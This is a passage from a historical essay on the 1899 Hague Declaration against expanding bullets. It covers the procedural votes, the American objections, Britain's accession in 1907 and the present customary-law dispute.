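The delegates also disagreed about which text to vote on first. Crozier, White and Captain Mahan, the American naval expert, wanted to vote on the American text as an amendment and then on the article, amended or not, so that every state would record its opinion of both. Their opponents said the commission's article should come first because Crozier's text was a new proposition, not an amendment. They had a point, since Crozier was replacing the whole sentence. Holls replied that a substitute, like an amendment, must be voted on before the original, and that every member of a schoolboy debating society in America knew this.

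The conference voted 17 to 8 against giving the American text priority. Belgium, China and Serbia joined the five states that had supported White's motion, and Luxembourg again did not vote. The delegates then adopted the commission's article, and the American text never came to a vote.

Crozier thought the First Commission had also refused him priority in June because of a custom at The Hague. The conference seemed to take the most radical proposal first, since adopting it would dispose of the milder ones and save time. But Crozier had just argued that his own text was stricter, in which case the custom favoured the Americans. The majority must have believed that its own article was more radical, so the dispute over procedure was partly a continuation of the dispute over vagueness.

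A vote on the American text would probably not have changed the result. Holls himself saw "every reason to believe" that the conference would have rejected it, and five of the eight states that wanted it voted on first later voted for the ban. But because the conference refused to hold that vote, it is impossible to say how many governments would have accepted a ban based on a bullet's effects.

### Bullets that tumble

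Crozier's warning about bullets that turn end over end can be checked against the bullets armies later used. In 1914 the army doctor Stevenson wrote that Germany's new sharp-pointed rifle bullet tended to "tumble" inside the body at the slightest resistance, with grievous consequences. According to Chas, Stevenson found it ironic that this bullet was called more humane than the British Mark III, IV and V. Stevenson was hardly impartial, since he had defended the British bullets in 1898 and his country was now at war with Germany. But the effect is real and not limited to German bullets. Spin keeps a bullet travelling point first through air, but flesh is far denser. Chas cites Coupland and Loye's observation that fully jacketed bullets stay stable in tissue for a variable distance before turning side-on.

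A bullet presents a much larger area when it turns side-on than when it travels point first. Approximating the bullet as a plain cylinder of length *L* and diameter *d*, the area is π*d*²/4 point first and *Ld* side-on, which is larger by a factor of 4*L*/(π*d*). For a bullet three to four times as long as it is wide, the factor is between about 3.8 and 5.1. A pointed bullet gains somewhat less because it tapers. An expanding bullet would have to roughly double its diameter to present as much area. The wound also depends on where the bullet turns, since one that turns late may leave an arm or a leg first.

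Crozier was therefore right about the gap. A tumbling bullet can have a complete jacket and keep its shape, so the 1899 wording does not cover it. Coupland and Loye similarly wrote in 2003 that following the strict wording does not always prevent the very large wounds the Declaration was meant to eliminate.

His prediction that the ban would drive designers to such bullets is harder to believe. A pointed nose reduces air resistance and gives a flatter flight, which Crozier had listed among the things armies wanted. Armies therefore had a reason to adopt pointed bullets even if they had no wish to evade the Declaration. Von Schwarzhoff had also told the conference that Germany, like the United States, did not intend to use a bullet of the prohibited class, so Germany did not obviously need a substitute.

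Crozier's text might not have prohibited the pointed bullet. The German army could have said that it chose the bullet for its range and that the tumbling was incidental, and under his text the army itself would have been the judge. Customary law now contains a general prohibition of weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, yet armies still use jacketed bullets that can turn side-on in the body.

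The majority's narrower rule has a better record of compliance. Coupland and Loye knew of allegations that states had broken it, but no proven violations, and thought it could be regarded as an effective treaty. It may have succeeded partly because it required little change, since few armies besides Britain's had used expanding bullets in combat. It is also easier to apply than Crozier's rule would have been, because an inspector can cut open a cartridge and see whether the jacket covers the core, while Crozier's rule would have required agreement on how badly a soldier needs to be hurt.

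## Who voted against or abstained, and why did Britain join in 1907?

The ban gained support at each stage, but it seems to have lost two states along the way. Hull gives the totals:

| Stage | For | Against | Abstained | Took no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommission, 31 May | 19 | Britain | Austria-Hungary | Five states, not named |
| First Commission, 22 June | 20 | Britain, United States | Portugal | China, Luxembourg, Mexico |
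| Plenary, 21 July | 22 | Britain, United States | Portugal | Luxembourg |

### The American change of vote

In the May vote on bullets, only Britain voted against the ban and only Austria-Hungary abstained, so every other delegation that took part must have voted for it. Hull does not name the 21 delegations that took part, but Holls lists the 21 that took part in the subcommission's vote on automatic rifles, including the United States and Portugal. If the same 21 took part in the vote on bullets, both countries voted for the ban.

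The later totals fit this reading. Removing the United States and Portugal from the 19 votes in May leaves 17. Austria-Hungary then joined those 17, and Greece and Montenegro, which are missing from the rifle list, voted in the full commission, bringing the total to 20. China and Mexico brought it to 22 in July. This is still an inference, since one delegation could have missed the vote on bullets and another could have taken its place.

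Neither Hull nor Holls explains the American change. When Gilinsky presented his text, the American delegate said only that he believed his government would find it acceptable. Crozier's report to his delegation states that he first joined the debate on bullets on 22 June. It lists the rifle vote state by state but omits the May vote on bullets. The State Department's dislike of limits on inventions can't explain the change by itself, because the delegates had instructions reflecting it before the conference opened.

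The American vote in favour was probably provisional. Ardagh called the May vote a "first reading", and Crozier then had three weeks to study the wording. Ardagh may also have persuaded Crozier, but Crozier's main objection, that armies might adopt still smaller calibres, did not depend on anything Ardagh said about the dum-dum.

### Portugal's abstention

Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. Portugal abstained in both June and July and then did not sign the declaration. Accounts often omit this. The Spectator reported on 24 June that "the whole of the non-Anglo-Saxon delegates" had condemned the British bullet, and Chas writes that every delegation except Britain and the United States voted for the ban.

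Neither Hull nor Holls records why Portugal abstained. Portugal signed the declaration against asphyxiating gas at the same conference, so it had no general objection to banning weapons. On 21 July it supported the Americans in both procedural votes, which suggests it wanted a different text or a compromise. But Denmark and Greece did the same and then voted for the ban. Portugal had colonies in Africa and an old alliance with Britain, and either could have influenced it, though this is guesswork.

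### Signing and the remaining clauses

Hull writes that all 26 states signed except Britain, the United States and Portugal. This seems inconsistent with the British government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (UK Treaty Series, 1907), which lists only 15 signatories and records eight more states, including Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Japan, as having acceded between 1900 and 1904.

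The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, the official register of the parties, supports Hull. It lists the eight as signatories and gives the dates in the British paper as the dates they ratified, or confirmed their signatures. The eight had probably signed later in 1899, before the December deadline, on documents still dated 29 July.

Crozier had advised the American delegation to sign the declaration on balloons but not the one on expanding bullets. Fourteen states ratified the ban on expanding bullets on 4 September 1900. Turkey ratified it only on 12 June 1907, three days before the second Hague conference opened.

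Besides the sentence on bullets and the reciprocity clause, the Declaration contains rules about when the promise lapses and how a state can join or leave:

- It stops binding the parties in a war between them once a state outside the treaty joins either side.
- Any other state can accede by writing to the Dutch government.
- A party can withdraw by giving written notice, which takes effect after a year and affects only that party.

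Under the rule about outsiders, a state that had not joined the Declaration could enter a war between members and so release them from the ban. If France and Germany had gone to war in 1901, the ban would have bound both. If Britain had then entered the war, the ban would no longer have bound either, even if no British soldier fired an expanding bullet. Britain's absence therefore weakened the promise the European powers had made to one another.

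A government had to give a year's notice to withdraw from the Declaration, which made it hard to drop the ban just because a war looked likely. But the Declaration provided no inspectors, court or penalty for a government that broke it.

### What Britain fired in South Africa

Ministers said little about the ban in the House of Commons while the conference was sitting. On 5 June John Dillon, an Irish nationalist, asked Balfour whether the government would tell its delegates not to oppose the ban in the full conference. According to Hansard, Balfour replied that the conference's members had agreed to keep their proceedings secret.

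On 10 July the Irish nationalist Michael Davitt asked George Wyndham, the under-secretary for war, about the Mark IV bullet. Wyndham confirmed that the army had sent a supply to South Africa and that the bullet was "constructed to expand on impact". One member called out "Hear, hear". Dillon, another Irish nationalist, shouted "Shame!" and had to apologise to the Speaker (Hansard).

The next day Wyndham said that the Mark IV had been the British army's service bullet since February 1898 (Hansard, 11 July). Sixteen months after that date, Ardagh told the First Commission that the English army was using the fully jacketed bullet. Some troops may still have had the older ammunition, but Ardagh's address gave the delegates a misleading picture.

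Davitt also asked for the results of the surgical experiments on the Mark IV. Wyndham refused because the reports contained confidential information, but said that the experimenters had not lost sight of "the humanitarian aspect". Ten days later Crozier complained in the plenary that nobody had produced evidence about the British bullet, although the War Office had evidence on at least the Mark IV and had declined to publish it.

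War with the two Boer republics began on 11 October. On 26 October Dillon asked whether British troops in South Africa were using the kind of hollow-pointed bullet the conference had condemned. "No such bullet has been used," Wyndham answered, according to Hansard. He said the troops had the Mark II and that he had shown Dillon a sample in the previous session. Dillon remembered a bullet with a hollow point, and Wyndham offered to show him another.

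Wyndham's July and October answers can both be true if the army replaced the Mark IV before the fighting began. He did not say when or why it had done so. The Declaration did not require the change, because Britain had not signed it and it was not yet in force. Even if Britain had signed, it would have made no legal difference, because the Boer republics were not parties.

The timing suggests that the vote at The Hague had some influence, and in 1907 a British officer acknowledged that the Declaration had led the government to give up its expanding bullets. But he was speaking eight years later, and his statement doesn't show how much the vote mattered compared with other possible reasons. The government may have feared that the Boers, who had modern rifles, would respond with expanding bullets of their own. It may also have disliked the idea of using a condemned bullet against opponents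 of European descent. The army could have had technical reasons too.

Whatever the reason, the decision weakened the British case. The government sent its soldiers to war with a bullet that it had said, three months earlier, did not have enough stopping power. Complaints about the bullet continued. Chas cites an 1899 newspaper report that Boers hit by Lee-Metford bullets did not realise it until long afterwards. This is weak evidence, for the same reason as the reports from Chitral.

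### General Davis tries again

The second Hague conference met in 1907. Russia included the item "Declarations of 1899" in its programme for the conference and added that one of them had expired and might need renewal. This was the five-year ban on attacks from balloons.

On 10 July General Davis of the American delegation reopened the question of bullets by proposing a new text to a subcommission. It was almost identical to Crozier's and kept the word "immediately".

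Beernaert, who had presided over the debates on bullets in 1899, was in the chair again. On 7 August, at the subcommission's last meeting, he said nobody had asked to revise the declarations on gas and bullets. Lord Reay then announced that Britain would join the one on gas. Beernaert said he considered any discussion of the one on bullets inadmissible. The Declaration had no expiry date, no party had given the year's notice to withdraw, and neither a revision nor the American proposal was on the programme.

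Nobody objected. The British and Portuguese delegates announced that their countries would join the ban on expanding bullets, Beernaert congratulated the conference on "these precious adhesions", and the subcommission closed. The United States was now the only state from the 1899 conference that had not joined the treaty.

Davis protested the next day in the full commission. He found it hard to understand how Beernaert could say that nobody had asked for a revision when the American proposal was before the subcommission. He also rejected the idea that a state had to give notice of withdrawal before it could propose a change. The United States had never signed the Declaration, so it had nothing to withdraw from. He ended by appealing to the officers present not to forget the soldiers who bear the cruelties of battle.

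Beernaert agreed to put Davis's remarks on the record but ruled the question closed. He added that the 1899 conference had unanimously rejected the same proposal as insufficient, and that Crozier himself had then signed the Declaration.

Hull checked these last two statements against the official record and found both wrong. The conference had never voted on Crozier's text, and Crozier had not signed the Declaration. Hull also corrected a smaller error by Beernaert, who said the question had been before the commission when it had been before the subcommission.

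His argument about withdrawal was weak too. The Declaration requires a year's notice from a party leaving the treaty, but not from one proposing a new text. Beernaert's argument about the programme was stronger. The programme mentioned the 1899 declarations in general, but its only question about them concerned the one that had expired.

Beernaert probably had a practical reason as well. Britain had supported Crozier's wording in 1899 and had just agreed to accept the majority's, and a new debate might have given it a reason to wait. Hull does not attribute this motive to Beernaert, but it would explain why Beernaert was so firm about a proposal that might well have failed anyway.

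### Why Britain joined

Portugal acceded on 29 August and Britain on 30 August. Sir Henry Howard, the British minister at The Hague, notified the Dutch foreign minister in a short letter and sent a separate one for the ban on gas. Howard had been at the private meeting with van Karnebeek in July 1899. In his letter he quoted the bullet ban in full, including the construction details to which Britain had objected.

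Howard's letter gives no reason for the change beyond the foreign secretary's instructions. It also does not reserve a right to use expanding bullets in colonial wars, because the reciprocity clause made that unnecessary. The terms were essentially those Van Karnebeek had offered in 1899, so it was Britain's position that had changed by 1907.

Britain most likely joined because it would lose little by promising other parties not to use expanding bullets. It had already given up its own and had fought a large war with the Mark II.

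Joining also gave British soldiers some protection. As long as Britain stayed outside, the Declaration did not stop a French or German army from firing expanding bullets at them, the danger Lord Stanley had warned of in 1898. After the accession, any other state bound by the Declaration would have to observe the ban in a war with Britain, unless a state outside the Declaration joined the fighting.

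Diplomacy may have contributed. Britain joined the bans on bullets and gas on the same day, which looks like a general decision to join the remaining 1899 declarations rather than a new judgement about wounds. But these are inferences from the circumstances, and Howard's letter does not show that ministers had changed their minds about how much injury it takes to stop a man.

### The legal dispute today

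The Declaration is still in force. Nicaragua joined in October 1907. Ethiopia joined on 9 August 1935, making the ban binding between it and Italy, which invaded about two months later. India and Pakistan confirmed in 1950 that they had been bound since independence, so the treaty now covers India, where Clay's factory made the dum-dum. In 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed no withdrawals and no entry for the United States. The latest addition was Ukraine, which in 2015 confirmed obligations inherited from the Soviet Union.

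Many states have never joined the 1899 treaty, so the main argument today is about customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as a legal duty. The Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that expanding bullets are forbidden in both international and civil wars. That ban is much wider than the treaty's because it applies whether or not the enemy has made the same promise.

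The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to use these bullets in an international war and repeats the 1899 description of them. A 2010 amendment extends the crime to civil wars for states that accept it. The court's definition of the crime also requires that the person know the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wound.

The court therefore combines a test of a bullet's construction and behaviour with a test of its effect, as Andrew White wanted to do on 21 July 1899. White's article would have widened the ban by forbidding bullets that failed either test, whereas the court's definition narrows it because a prosecutor has to prove that a bullet fails both.

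The United States rejects the view that customary law forbids all expanding bullets. A 2013 review reaffirmed the American position that an expanding bullet is unlawful only if it is calculated to cause superfluous injury. This test is close to what Crozier and Davis proposed, and it has the same weakness, because each army is the first to judge its own bullets.

Most armies do use fully jacketed rifle bullets, but this alone does not prove the Red Cross's position, because they may do so for penetration or reliability rather than because they think the law requires it. The American government has also objected to the rule since 1899. Under a common view of customary law, a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it, so the United States could remain free to use expanding bullets even if the rule binds every other state.
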